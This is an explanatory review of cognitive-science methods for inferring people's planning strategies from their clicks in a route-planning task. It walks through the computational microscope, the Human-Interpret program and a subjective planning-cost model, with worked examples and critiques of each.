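Even a complete record of someone's clicks can fit several strategies. In the web of cash, Ana uncovered far ends worth −48, +24 and +48 and then stopped, because her rule was to stop at the first +48. Someone who always uncovers exactly three far ends could have made the same clicks, and so could someone who stops after two ends in a row worth at least +24. If the three ends lay in three different directions, the clicks could also have come from someone checking one end per direction.

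The computational microscope of Jain and colleagues is a method for choosing between such explanations. It requires a list of candidate strategies, a click model that gives the probability of each click under each strategy, and an assumption about how people change strategy between trials. From these it infers the sequence of strategies that best explains a person's clicks. It uses the same logic as the Bayesian classifier that Costa-Gomes and colleagues applied to games, but allows the strategy to change from trial to trial.

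### Writing the list

Jain and colleagues wrote their list of strategies by hand. They went one at a time through the click sequences of 164 people, who had each planned about 30 routes in the web whose far ends vary most. If a strategy already on the list could have produced the sequence, they moved on to the next. If not, they added a new strategy. When they could see no pattern, they attributed the sequence to random clicking. By the time the list accounted for every sequence, it had 79 strategies. According to Skirzyński and colleagues, this took about 120 days.

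*Measuring how people learn how to plan* (Jain, Callaway and Lieder, 2019) described an earlier version with only 38 strategies. The longer list includes standard search orders such as breadth-first, depth-first and best-first search, as well as not planning at all. Many of the others are close variants of each other. Besides Ana's rule, for example, the list includes uncovering one more end after finding a +48, stopping at the first gain of any size, and uncovering all but one of the far ends.

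The list of strategies includes random clicking, which can produce any sequence of clicks, so the list's ability to account for every sequence is weak evidence for it. The more important measure is how much better the other strategies explain the clicks than random clicking does.

To measure that, Jain and colleagues treat each strategy as a procedure that chooses at random when several places fit the strategy equally well. Someone who follows Ana's rule perfectly has six far ends to choose from, then five, then four, and is certain to stop after the +48. The probability of her exact clicks is therefore 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/120. Someone checking one end per direction has six choices, then four, then two, so if Ana's ends lay in different directions, the probability is 1/48. On this trial alone, the strategy Ana wasn't using is 2.5 times as likely as the one she was using. A second trial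 could easily reverse this. If her first click reveals a +48 and she stops, she can't be checking one end per direction, since that would take two more clicks.

### The click model

Real people also slip, get bored or click on the wrong circle. If the model ruled out every click that didn't fit a strategy perfectly, a single stray click would rule out the strategy as well. Jain and colleagues therefore use a "softmax" formula, in which every click is possible under every strategy, but clicks that suit the strategy are more likely:

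$$P(d_t \mid S) = \prod_{i} \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{51} w_k^{(S)} f_k(c_i, b_i)\right)}{\sum_{c}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{51} w_k^{(S)} f_k(c, b_i)\right)}$$

Here d_t is the series of clicks on trial t, c_i is the i-th click and b_i is the belief state just before it. The decision to stop counts as a final click. Each feature f_k is a number that describes a possible click in a given belief state, and w_k is the weight that strategy S gives to that feature. The formula scores every available click by adding up its weighted features, divides the scores by τ, and turns them into probabilities. It then multiplies the probabilities of the clicks that the person made.

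Some of the 51 features describe a place's position, such as how many steps away it is or whether it is a far end. Others depend on what the person has already uncovered, such as the value of the place before the one being considered or how many of its neighbours have been uncovered. A third group concerns stopping, such as whether the last value uncovered was the highest possible.

Ana's strategy needs only two features in a simplified version. Suppose it gives a weight of 3 to "this place is a far end" and a weight of 8 to a feature that equals −1 for every click once the last value uncovered was a +48, and 0 before that. Stopping always scores 0. Before the first click, each of the six far ends scores 3, and each of the other six places scores 0. With τ = 1, the probability that Ana starts with a far end is

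$$\frac{6e^3}{6e^3 + 6 + 1} \approx 0.95$$

After her third click reveals a +48, the three remaining far ends score 3 − 8 = −5 and the other places score −8, so she stops with a probability of about 0.98. The temperature τ controls how closely people follow the strategy. If τ is 2 instead of 1, these two probabilities fall to 0.79 and 0.74. As τ rises further, the clicks under every strategy become closer to random.

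To set the weights, Jain and colleagues ran each of their 79 procedures on a computer, recorded the clicks, and chose the weights that made those clicks most likely, without using human data. The program estimates τ separately for each participant from that person's data.

### Grouping strategies into types

With so many close variants on the list, researchers often care more about the general kind of strategy than about the exact one. Jain and colleagues therefore grouped the 79 strategies by how similar the clicks are that they produce. Their measure of the distance between two strategies is

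$$\Delta(s_1,s_2) = \mathrm{KL}\left[p(d \mid s_1),\, p(d \mid s_2)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[p(d \mid s_2),\, p(d \mid s_1)\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p, q] = \sum_d p(d)\,\log\frac{p(d)}{q(d)}$$

The first term measures how much more likely the click sequences produced by strategy s₁ are under s₁ than under s₂, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The second term does the same for the sequences that s₂ produces, with the strategies swapped. Both terms are necessary because they usually differ. Suppose two strategies differ only in one decision, where s₁ stops with a probability of 0.9 and s₂ with a probability of 0.5. The first term is then 0.37 and the second is 0.51, so the distance is 0.88. Whole trials have too many possible sequences to add up, so Jain and colleagues estimated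 the distances from simulated clicks.

They then used Ward's method, which starts with each strategy in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the differences within groups. Merging can continue until only one group remains, and the method doesn't determine where to stop. Jain and colleagues chose the level that gave them "the most interpretable clusters", which had 13 types.

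Some types are easy to recognise. One contains three forms of breadth-first search, and another contains Ana's strategy and nine similar ones. But 17 of the 79 strategies are in a "miscellaneous" type and have little in common. The type that Jain and colleagues call "myopic planning" also includes a strategy that is not short-sighted and is almost the same as Ana's. It uncovers both far ends in one direction before trying the next, and stops at the first +48. Anyone who uses the type labels should therefore check which strategies each type contains.

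### From single trials to a sequence

To infer the strategy used on a trial, Jain and colleagues apply the click model to that trial's clicks and also use the neighbouring trials as evidence. It would be simpler to take each trial separately and pick the strategy that makes its clicks most likely, but a single trial can be ambiguous, as Ana's was. Neighbouring trials help because people often use the same strategy several times in a row.

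They do this with a hidden Markov model. "Hidden" means that nobody can observe the strategy directly, only the clicks it leads to. "Markov" means that the strategy on one trial depends only on the strategy on the trial before, and not on anything earlier. The person keeps the same strategy with probability p_stay, and otherwise jumps to any of the other 78 with equal probability:

$$P(S_{t+1}=s \mid S_t) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{stay}} & \text{if } s = S_t \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-p_{\text{stay}}}{78} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

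All 79 strategies are equally likely on the first trial. The joint probability of a sequence of strategies and all of the clicks over T trials is then

$$P(d, S_1, \dots, S_T) = \frac{1}{79}\,P(d_1 \mid S_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(S_t \mid S_{t-1})\,P(d_t \mid S_t)$$

In words, start with the chance of the first strategy and of the first trial's clicks under it. Then, for every later trial, multiply by the chance of moving to that trial's strategy and by the chance of its clicks. (The formula printed in the paper omits the clicks of the first trial, which is probably a slip.)

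Suppose there are only three strategies: goal-setting (G), myopic (M) and no planning. From one trial to the next, a person keeps the same strategy with probability 0.7 and switches to each of the other two with probability 0.15. On trials 1 and 3, the clicks clearly show G. On trial 2, the person clicks on a mixture of first steps and far ends. These clicks have a probability of 0.006 under M and 0.004 under G, and are practically impossible without planning. Taken alone, trial 2 favours M over G by 1.5 to 1.

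Only two sequences are now plausible. Since they agree on trials 1 and 3, the clicks on those trials cancel out of the comparison:

| Sequence | Moving from trial 1 to 2 | Clicks on trial 2 | Moving from trial 2 to 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-G-G | 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.7 | 0.00196 |
| G-M-G | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.000135 |

G-G-G is about 14.5 times as likely as G-M-G, so the model assigns G to trial 2 even though that trial's own clicks point slightly towards M. This is sensible if people rarely change strategy for one trial and then change back. A myopic trial between two goal-setting trials requires two switches, so before the clicks are considered, G-G-G is 0.49/0.0225, or about 22, times as likely as G-M-G. The model would assign M to trial 2 only if that trial's clicks were more than about 22 times as likely under M as under G.

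With 79 strategies and 30 trials, there are more than 10⁵⁶ possible sequences, far too many to compare one by one. The microscope finds the best one with the Viterbi algorithm, a standard shortcut for hidden Markov models. It is based on the observation that if the best sequence passes through G on trial 10, then its first ten trials must be the best way of arriving at G on trial 10. The algorithm therefore goes through the trials in order and keeps only the best route to each strategy:

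$$V_t(s) = P(d_t \mid s)\,\max_{s'}\left[V_{t-1}(s')\,P(s \mid s')\right]$$

V_t(s) is the probability of the best sequence that ends with strategy s on trial t. To calculate it, the algorithm takes every possible strategy s′ for the previous trial and multiplies V_{t−1}(s′) by the probability of moving from s′ to s. It then multiplies the highest of these products by the probability of the current clicks under s. After the last trial, it picks the strategy with the highest V and traces the sequence that led to it back to the first trial. Each trial requires 79 × 79 = 6,241 comparisons, which a computer does almost instantly.

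In the three-trial example, G already leads M by about 3 to 1 after trial 2, and trial 3 increases the lead to 14.5 to 1. So the strategy the microscope assigns to a trial depends on later clicks as well as earlier ones. This matters in studies of learning because if someone receives feedback after trial 10 and plans differently on trial 11, the clicks on trial 11 also influence the label for trial 10.

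The Viterbi algorithm also returns only the most probable sequence, not how much more probable it is than the alternatives. A trial that the model assigns to G with odds of 14.5 to 1 gets the same label as one it assigns with odds of 1.01 to 1.

### What smoothing gains and what it hides

Jain and colleagues tested the 2019 version on 300 simulated people with 31 trials each, so they knew the correct strategy for every trial. They identified the strategy correctly 81% of the time when they classified each trial separately, and about 88% of the time with the hidden Markov model, which also uses the neighbouring trials. The total distance between the inferred and true strategies fell by more than 40%, so the remaining mistakes were also less serious on average.

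However, the model can miss real changes that last only one trial, and the three-strategy example understates this risk. With 79 strategies and the same p_stay of 0.7, the remaining 0.3 is spread over 78 alternatives, so each has a probability of about 0.004. Staying is 182 times as likely as switching to any particular one. Staying for two transitions is therefore about 33,000 times as likely as switching away and back, compared with 22 times in the example.

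Suppose Ana is in a hurry on one trial and stops at the first gain, a +24 on her second click. With the simplified weights above, someone searching for a +48 would stop there with a probability of only about 1 in 87, while someone who stops at the first gain would certainly do so. The clicks are therefore 87 times as likely under the hurried strategy, but this is not nearly enough, and the model would still label the trial as a search for the +48. Two such trials in a row would raise the odds to about 7,600 to 1, which is still too low, so the model would detect a temporary change only if it lasted three trials. A lasting change requires one switch instead of two, so two trials would be enough.

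Trials with more clicks can contain far more evidence about which strategy a person used. When Jain and colleagues simulated breadth-first search through all 12 places, a typical trial was about 240,000 times as likely under that strategy as under the next-best candidate. One such trial would be identifiable even between two trials that used another strategy. Smoothing tends to hide brief changes between similar strategies, particularly on trials with few clicks. Someone who wants to know whether people occasionally cut their planning short should also look at the raw clicks.

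The strength of the smoothing depends on p_stay. Jain and colleagues try every value of p_stay from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, and search for the τ at which the best sequence of strategies makes the person's clicks most likely. Someone who really does change strategy very often should therefore get a lower p_stay and less smoothing.

### Do people switch abruptly or gradually?

The hidden Markov model treats every switch as a jump: someone who abandons Ana's strategy is as likely to move to breadth-first search as to a slight variation on what they were doing before. This seems unlikely if people learn by making small adjustments. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a gradual model, in which people prefer to move to similar strategies:

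$$P(S_{t+1}=s \mid S_t) = \frac{\exp\left(-\Delta(s, S_t)\right)}{\sum_{s'}\exp\left(-\Delta(s', S_t)\right)}$$

Here the probability of moving to a strategy falls exponentially with its distance Δ from the current one. A third, mixed model allows both kinds of change.

The results supported the abrupt model. Jain and colleagues measured the distance between strategies in six ways, two based on clicks, two on feature weights and two on groups of features, and none of these measures predicted which strategy people would switch to. The abrupt model also scored best on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that favour a close fit to the data and penalise each extra parameter.

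This is a reasonable basis for choosing a model, but it is weak evidence that people learn in leaps. People often repeat strategies, and the abrupt model has a parameter for how often they do so, while the gradual model does not. The gradual model may therefore have fitted worse because it predicted repetition poorly, rather than because it was wrong about the size of the changes. The 2019 results were also mixed. The abrupt model fitted 63% of people best, the gradual model 30% and the mixed model 7%, yet Jain and colleagues classified 59% of the individual changes as gradual.

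The choice of model also makes little difference to the strategy labels. In the 2019 simulations, the three models recovered the correct strategy on 88.3% to 88.5% of trials.

### How well does it recover known strategies?

To test the full version, Jain and colleagues simulated 2,500 people planning 31 routes each, with 500 people for each of five accounts of how people change strategy. They then compared the microscope's labels with the strategies that had produced the clicks.

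| How the simulated people changed strategy | Correct strategy | Correct type |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptly | 88% | 96% |
| Sometimes abruptly, sometimes gradually | 82% | 94% |
| Gradually | 77% | 91% |
| At random | 76% | 91% |
| By learning which strategies earn most | 76% | 90% |
| All together | 80% | 92% |

Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Accuracy is highest when the simulated people change strategies abruptly, as the microscope assumes, but it stays above 75% even when this assumption is wrong. Most of the information therefore comes from the clicks, and the assumption about switching improves accuracy modestly.

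These figures are an upper limit on how well the method can work with people. The simulated clicks came from the same 79 strategies that the microscope chooses between, using the same click model and weights. The correct strategy was therefore always on the list, and every departure from it was the kind of random slip that the formula describes. A real person may use a strategy that isn't on the list, or may slip in systematic ways, for example by starting at the top of the screen whenever several places are equally good. The simulations show that the program works and that the 79 strategies are different enough to tell apart, but not that people use them.

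Accuracy also varies between strategies, which the average doesn't show. In another test, Jain and colleagues simulated 1,000 separate trials of each strategy and classified each trial without using neighbouring trials. They recovered most strategies between 60% and 100% of the time, with an average of about 92%. The exception was a strategy of uncovering two more far ends after the first gain, which they recovered only 15% of the time. They mostly confused it with a strategy of uncovering one more end after the first value of at least +24.

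Ana's strategy, the one people use most in this web, was identified less reliably than average, at 75%, because in one trial out of four her first click reveals a +48 and she stops. Someone who stops at the first gain would do the same, and so would someone who only ever uncovers one far end. Jain and colleagues classed the microscope's inference of a strategy as highly confident if, on a typical trial, that strategy was at least 1.5 times as likely as the runner-up. Six strategies, including Ana's, fell short of this level in both the three-step web and a five-step version, and together they accounted for 44% of all human click sequences. The strategies people use are therefore harder to tell apart than the average strategy on the list. The mistakes are often harmless, though, since in more than half of the uncertain cases in the three-step web, the alternatives belonged to the same type.

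### How well does it fit real clicks?

For real people, nobody knows the correct strategy, so researchers can only check how well the inferred one predicts the clicks. Jain and colleagues calculated the average probability of a click under the best-fitting strategy and compared it with random clicking:

| Task | Best-fitting strategy | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, far ends vary most | 0.38 | 0.10 |
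| Three steps, same range everywhere | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Three steps, first steps vary most | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Five steps, far ends vary most | 0.19 | 0.03 |

An average probability of 0.38 is close to the best possible result for trials like Ana's, because even a perfect model couldn't predict which of six equally good far ends she will click on first. If she follows her strategy without mistakes, her three clicks and her decision to stop have probabilities of 1/6, 1/5, 1/4 and 1, which average 0.40. The comparison is rough, because the 0.38 also includes other kinds of trials, such as those where people don't click at all, which the right strategy predicts almost perfectly.

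The comparison with random clicking also slightly favours the strategies. The microscope picks whichever of 79 strategies best fits the clicks, so some will fit well by luck. The first task favours them further, because Jain and colleagues wrote the list of strategies to describe those same clicks. The other three tasks are a fairer test, and in them the clicks were still about 4.5 to 6 times as likely under the strategies as under random clicking, compared with about 4 times in the first task.

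However, a strategy can predict clicks much better than chance and still be the wrong one. Skirzyński and colleagues found a possible case when they used a different method on data from the same task. Their program grouped similar clicks into at most 20 clusters and described each one, without using the list of 79. It assigned 31% of the behaviour to a strategy of uncovering the far ends one direction at a time and stopping at the first +48. The microscope had assigned only 0.36% of trials to this strategy. Skirzyński and colleagues suspect that it had labelled many of these trials as Ana's strategy, which uncovers the ends in any order.

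The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because a method with 20 clusters has to group together behaviour that a list of 79 strategies can separate. But Skirzyński and colleagues also found that the one-direction-at-a-time strategy fitted these clicks significantly better than the strategy the microscope had assigned. For most purposes the mix-up would hardly matter, because under both strategies people look for a +48 and stop when they find it. It would matter when counting types of planning, because the one-direction-at-a-time strategy is grouped under "myopic planning", so correcting the labels would make people look more short-sighted on the basis of the same clicks.

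Jain and colleagues also checked that the labels change under conditions that should change how people plan. For example, the microscope detected that people used the best strategy more often after receiving feedback designed to teach it. This supports using the method to compare groups of people, where errors in individual labels partly cancel out. It is weaker evidence that the method can identify one person's strategy on a single trial.

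### What the model assumes about people and tasks

The microscope assumes that people use exactly one strategy on each trial. Suppose Ben uncovers the three first steps, realises that the large rewards must be further away, and changes his plan mid-trial to uncover the far ends. The list includes a strategy of uncovering the first steps and then the far ends, so the microscope would probably classify him as using that strategy from the start, and the results would not show when he learned something.

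The microscope also assumes that strategies never change. If someone slowly raises the value at which they are willing to stop, the microscope can only represent this as one or more jumps between strategies. Jain and colleagues considered tracking the 51 weights over time, which would allow for gradual change, but decided against it because the results would depend on their "somewhat arbitrary choice of features".

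The program also works only for webs that are symmetric and have no loops, because some of the features make no sense elsewhere. On an ordinary road map, for example, several roads can lead to the same town and a traveller can drive in circles, so a place has no single distance from the start and no clear set of neighbours at the same level. The ready-made program requires every click to cost the same. He and Lieder's task charged more for clicks on distant places, so they had to add new features before they could describe the best strategy for it. Jain and colleagues argue that the general approach would work for any task, but applying it to a different one would require new features and probably a new list of strategies.

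The microscope also leaves out two available sources of evidence, the time between clicks and the route the person finally takes. Lee, Gluck and Walsh's method for choices between options with several attributes combines the search record with choices and verbal reports, but it distinguishes only a few strategies.

The most doubtful part of the method is an additional step that translates strategies into psychological mechanisms. Jain and colleagues divide the 51 features into five groups, which they call decision systems and other factors. The "Pavlovian" group contains features related to an automatic attraction to gains and avoidance of losses. The "model-based metareasoning" group concerns how uncertain each reward is, and so how much a person could learn by looking. The other groups are simple habits and heuristics, the avoidance of mental effort, and rules for stopping. The relative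 influence of a group g is

$$\mathrm{RI}_g = \frac{|w_g|}{\sum_{h}|w_h|}$$

where w_g is the sum of the weights of the features in that group, with a minus sign for features that work against it. In words, a group's influence is its share of the total weight. Jain and colleagues use these shares to describe, for instance, how people come to rely more on metareasoning as they learn.

But the weights come from simulations of hand-written procedures, not from measurements of a person's mind, so everyone whom the microscope assigns to the same strategy gets the same five shares. The same clicks are also compatible with very different shares. In the web where the far ends vary most, all far ends are equally uncertain, and more uncertain than anything closer. Someone who clicks on them may be looking for the most uncertain places, which would count as metareasoning, or may just habitually click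 on the outermost circles, which would count as a heuristic. Since uncertainty in this web depends only on the number of steps from the start, replacing the weight on uncertainty with weights on position gives exactly the same probability for every click. The shares would change considerably, and we could not tell from any number of clicks in this web which version was correct.

Jain and colleagues tested this step with simulations, and the microscope accurately recovered rising and falling trends in each group's influence. But they calculated the true influence from the same weights, so the test shows only that the microscope can identify the strategies. A web in which some distant places had small, predictable rewards would distinguish between the two explanations. Someone looking for uncertainty would skip those places, while someone with a habit of clicking on the outermost circles would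 still click them.

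## Can a person's planning be described without a fixed list of strategies?

If a person uses a strategy that isn't on the list, the computational microscope labels their trials with the listed strategy that fits best, or as random clicking if no listed strategy fits better than chance. The "random" label therefore covers both people who click without any system and people whose system the researchers missed.

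Researchers have tried two ways to avoid a fixed list of strategies. One is to have a program learn strategies from the clicks and describe them in words. The other is to drop strategies altogether and describe each person by a few numbers that represent how effortful they find different kinds of thinking.

### Learning procedures from clicks

Skirzyński and colleagues took the first approach with a program called Human-Interpret. They tested it on the clicks of 180 people, who each planned 30 routes through the web whose far ends vary most.

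The program first groups similar click sequences. It describes each group with a softmax formula like the one in the click model, but with 19 features instead of 51, and fits the weights directly to people's clicks. The fitting method, expectation maximisation, works out how well each group's formula predicts each sequence, then adjusts each formula to suit the sequences that formula predicts best, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

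A list of 19 weights is hard to read, so the program next simulates clicks from each group and searches for a short logical rule that allows those clicks and excludes others. It builds the rule from more than 14,000 true-or-false statements, such as "this place is a far end" or "all the first steps are uncovered". For a group of people who click like Ana, the rule could be "the place is still covered, it is a far end, and no +48 has turned up yet". If no short rule covers all the simulated clicks, the program discards the least promising part of them and tries again. It accepts a rule if someone following it would earn about as much as someone clicking like the group.

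Finally, the program turns the rule into a procedure with words like "until" and "unless", drops conditions that don't help predict people's clicks, and replaces each remaining statement with a stock phrase. Ana's rule then reads roughly, "Click on covered far ends, and repeat until you have seen them all or the last one was a +48."

The program does this for every number of groups from 1 to 20 and picks a number with BIC. Since the output varies from run to run, Skirzyński and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the strategies that appeared in at least seven runs. A typical result contained five:

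| Strategy | Share found by Human-Interpret | Share found with the hand-made list |
|---|---|---|
| Far ends, one direction at a time, until a +48 | 31% | 0.36% |
| No clicks | 22.6% | 13.2% |
| Far ends in any order, until a +48 | 16.7% | 36.6% |
| All far ends, one direction at a time | 6.3% | not on the list |
| Random clicks | 4.3% | 1.2% |

Four of the five strategies the program found are on the hand-made list, and these four cover 51% of the behaviour according to the microscope's labels. Only two of them are ways of planning, and both involve searching the far ends for a +48. The other two are "no clicks" and "random clicks". The program also reproduced the catch-all category, which a method without a list might have avoided.

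Skirzyński and colleagues report a precision of 80% (four matches out of five) and a recall of 40%. They calculated recall over the ten listed strategies that appeared in any of 21 runs. Over all 79 listed strategies, it would be 5%. They also chose the cutoff of seven runs because it gave the best agreement with the hand-made list, and nobody would have such a list for a new task.

A more basic problem is that the test used the hand-made list as the correct answer. If Human-Interpret had found a real strategy that Jain and colleagues overlooked, the test would have counted it as an error. So the test shows that the program can recover some common strategies without being told what they are, but not that it can find new ones, which is the main reason for wanting it. The best evidence that it can is indirect. The program found that the one-direction-at-a-time strategy is common, which probably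 corrected an error in the microscope's labels.

Human-Interpret missed the third most common strategy on the hand-made list because its vocabulary had no statement for "second-highest reward". In this strategy, which accounts for about 6% of trials, people uncover far ends until two in a row are worth +24. The researcher still has to supply a fixed list, but of words rather than strategies. This is an improvement, since a few words can form many rules, but the researcher has to guess which words will be needed to describe people's rules.

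Other failures came from the grouping. The "no clicks" description matched its group's formula perfectly but fitted the people in the group badly, so the group must have included people who did click. The one strategy that wasn't on the list, uncovering all far ends, was probably a listed strategy without its stopping rule. The program had discarded the clicks that would have revealed the rule because it couldn't describe them. It used only 67% of the simulated clicks to find its descriptions but counted the behaviour behind the rest towards each strategy's share, so the shares in the table are too high for at least some strategies.

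Human-Interpret is much faster than reading click sequences by hand. The whole analysis took 20 days, including two weeks on the vocabulary, instead of 120. But it describes planning more coarsely. People's clicks were about 3.0 times as likely under its strategies as under random clicking, compared with 3.9 times under the hand-made list.

### Describing a person by what thinking costs them

Ana and Ben may not follow different rules at all. They may both click whenever a click seems worth the trouble, but differ in what they find troublesome. Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*, builds a model on this idea. It starts from the metalevel MDP, which treats each click as an action with a cost and a benefit, and replaces the single fee per click with a sum of five costs:

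$$\text{cost} = w_{\text{effort}} + w_{\text{depth}}\,d + w_{\text{dist}}\,\ell + w_{\text{fwd}}\,F + w_{\text{back}}\,B$$

Here d is the number of steps from the start to the place, and ℓ is the distance on the screen from the previous click. F is 1 if the place just before this one is still covered, and 0 otherwise, so a person with a high w_fwd prefers to search forwards. B is 1 if this place isn't a far end and the person has uncovered nothing just beyond it, so a person with a high w_back prefers to work backwards. The five weights w differ from person to person.

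The benefit of a click is how much it improves the best available route on average, assuming the person stops right afterwards. Researchers call this the click's "myopic" value, which is unrelated to Ben's myopic strategy. The probability of a click is proportional to exp(V/β), where V is the click's benefit minus its cost and a higher β means noisier choices.

Take the first click in the web whose far ends vary most. Without any clicks, every route is worth 0 on average. A far end shows +48 or +24 half of the time, and the person then takes the route to it. Otherwise they take another route, still worth 0. The benefit is (48 + 24)/4 = 18. The same calculation gives 3 for a second step and 1.5 for a first step. The table shows what remains after subtracting the cost, for people who have only a depth cost:

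| Depth weight | First step | Second step | Far end | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 18 | Click a far end |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | Click a far end |
| 5 | −3.5 | −7 | 3 | Click a far end |
| 7 | −5.5 | −11 | −3 | Stop |

In this web, a depth cost never makes a first step the best opening click, even though it might seem the obvious explanation for short-sighted planning. As the depth cost rises, first steps stop being worth a click long before far ends do. To open as Ben does, a person would need a w_fwd of more than 13, and the highest value Felso allowed was 10. The model can therefore represent Ben only as someone who chooses noisily, even if he is consistent. Cost weights avoid the need for a fixed list of strategies, but they rule out some that people could easily follow.

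### Inferring the costs

To estimate the weights, Felso uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The experimenter already knows what the places are worth, so the unknown "reward" here is the cost of each click:

$$P(w,\beta \mid \text{clicks}) \propto P(w,\beta)\prod_t P(c_t \mid b_t, w, \beta)$$

A combination of weights is plausible if it makes the observed clicks c_t likely, given the belief states b_t in which the person made them. Felso tried six values for each weight and four for β, which gives 31,104 combinations, and treated them all as equally likely before seeing the clicks. The method assumes that people no longer change how they plan, so it uses only the last 20 of a person's 40 trials.

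In the first experiment, with 122 people, the model with all five costs fitted the group better than any model with fewer. It gave people's clicks an average probability of 0.37, close to the 0.38 that the microscope achieved with other participants in the same web. But when Felso compared the models person by person, models with only one or two costs were best for most people, and the full model was best for almost nobody. Models with a depth cost of any size accounted for only about 20 of the 122. This may be partly because 74 people mostly used the same near-optimal strategy of looking at far ends first, which leaves little variation for five weights to explain.

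The full model also fitted best in data from 116 people who had planned in the other two versions of the web, one where the first steps vary most and one where all steps vary equally.

Simulations suggest that 20 trials are enough for a rough estimate of a person's weights. Felso simulated 122 people with known weights and then estimated those weights from the simulated clicks. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.77 for the depth weight and 0.88 for the distance weight, but only 0.54 for the effort weight.

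### An experiment with known costs

Nobody knows the true weights for real people, so in a second experiment, with 335 people, Felso added a wait of known length after each click. The wait in seconds was an effort cost of 2, 5 or 10, plus a depth cost of 0, 2, 5 or 10 for every step from the start to the place clicked. Someone with an effort cost of 2 and a depth cost of 5 waited 7 seconds after clicking on a first step and 17 seconds after clicking on a far end, three steps from the start. Everyone also planned 15 routes without waiting, as a baseline.

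The waits reduced the share of clicks on far ends from 75% to 57%, and the share fell further for people with a higher depth cost. They also reduced the number of clicks per trial from 3.6 to 1.7, but people with a higher effort cost did not click noticeably less than those with a lower one.

Felso then tried to infer from the estimated weights whether a person's added depth cost was high or low, and reached a balanced accuracy of 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for people with high costs and people with low costs, and guessing gives 50%. The dissertation's abstract describes this result as reliable recovery "for around 70% of people", but the figure measures how often the high-or-low classification is correct, not the share of people for whom the method works. For the effort cost, the balanced accuracy was 51%.

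Estimates of the exact depth cost were worse. On new data, their root-mean-square error was 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, while guessing the average of the four assigned values for everyone would give an error of about 3.8. The test may be a little unfair to the method, since a second of waiting doesn't bother everyone equally, so the cost a person felt may have differed from the assigned cost. Still, these results support using the weights to compare groups, but not to score individuals.

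### Are the costs a trait?

If the weights describe a lasting trait, they should be related to how a person plans elsewhere. In a third experiment, Felso had 710 people plan 40 routes each and fill in questionnaires about planning, impulsivity, life satisfaction and psychiatric symptoms. They also took an intelligence test and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

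Felso had registered the analysis in advance. For each of 15 measures, it tested whether adding the five weights and β improved a prediction based on age, gender and intelligence. Adding them improved none of the 15 predictions. The study had a 97% chance of detecting an effect that explained about 5% of the variance, so a substantial link is unlikely, but the result doesn't rule out a small one.

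Exploratory analyses found some weak correlations. People with a higher depth cost were slightly older (0.11), more apathetic (0.11) and less prone to obsessive-compulsive symptoms (−0.09). With so many correlations tested, some of this size will appear by chance. After correction for this, only two remained significant, with people who had a higher distance cost scoring lower on intelligence (−0.13) and on the Cognitive Reflection Test (−0.15). Even the larger of these accounts for only about 2% of the variance. The link between depth cost and age disappeared when Felso left out the 41 people who always searched forwards, so it came from a small group with an unusual way of clicking.

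The null result may be because questionnaires measure what people say about themselves, or because planning a spider's route has little to do with planning a week. It isn't specific to the cost model, since the microscope's strategy labels did not predict the questionnaires either. A more basic problem is that Felso never measured the same person twice under the same conditions on different days, so nobody knows whether someone with a high depth cost today will have one next week. Until someone shows that they will, a weight is best read as a summary of 20 trials in one game, and I see no basis in these data for calling it a trait.

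The weights are also hard to tell apart. Far ends are further away both in steps and on the screen, so reluctance to think ahead and reluctance to move the mouse produce similar clicks. A layout in which all places are equally far from the cursor would help. It is harder to tell whether people look ahead less because it takes effort or because they care less about later rewards, a problem that also affects inference from choices. Felso tested this by adding a discount rate and a curved value of money to the model. The larger model fitted the clicks better by BIC, but Felso rejected it because people simulated with it did not resemble the real participants in how often they clicked on far ends (the correlation was 0.23, against 0.59 for the model with five costs). That decision is reasonable, but two standard checks gave conflicting results, so click records alone do not remove the ambiguity.

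### Which description carries over to a new task?

| | Hand-made list | Learned procedures | Cost weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can describe | Any rule that someone has written down | Any short rule that the vocabulary can state | Any clicks that pay off under some set of costs, plus noise |
| Data needed | One trial and its neighbours, once the list exists | About 5,400 trials from 180 people together | About 20 trials per person |
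| Needed for a new task | New strategies and features | New vocabulary and new clicks | Only the new task's rewards and layout |

The main advantage of cost weights, shown in the last row, is that they predict how a person's planning will change between environments, which a strategy label such as "no planning" does not. Someone with a depth weight of 7 should not plan at all in the web where the far ends vary most. In the web where the first steps vary most, they should start looking, because inspecting a first step has a benefit of 18 and a cost of only 7.

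However, Felso did not test whether one person's weights predict their clicks in another web. Different people planned in each version, and Felso estimated their weights separately. The average w_back was 4.3 when the far ends varied most, 2.1 when all steps varied equally and 1.2 when the first steps varied most. If the weights measured only the person, groups of similar people should have similar averages. The differences suggest that the weights also depend on the web, for example because people pick up habits that work well there.

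The hand-made list has a better record so far, since it also predicted clicks well in three tasks that Jain and colleagues had not designed it for. Skirzyński and colleagues evaluated Human-Interpret on a single web. They suggest that it could be extended to chess by giving players a second board for trying out moves before choosing one, but someone would again have to write a suitable vocabulary.

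### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks don't need a list of strategies or a vocabulary for describing them. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks with one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people. Each unit holds one number that changes after every trial, so researchers can plot how a reward or its absence shifts the next choice. These networks often predicted choices better than established models.

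One of the tasks, the two-stage task, is relevant to planning. Each first choice usually leads to the same one of two situations, but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may bring a reward. People who take these odds into account choose differently from those who just repeat whatever was rewarded. In data from 1,961 people, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted choices best.

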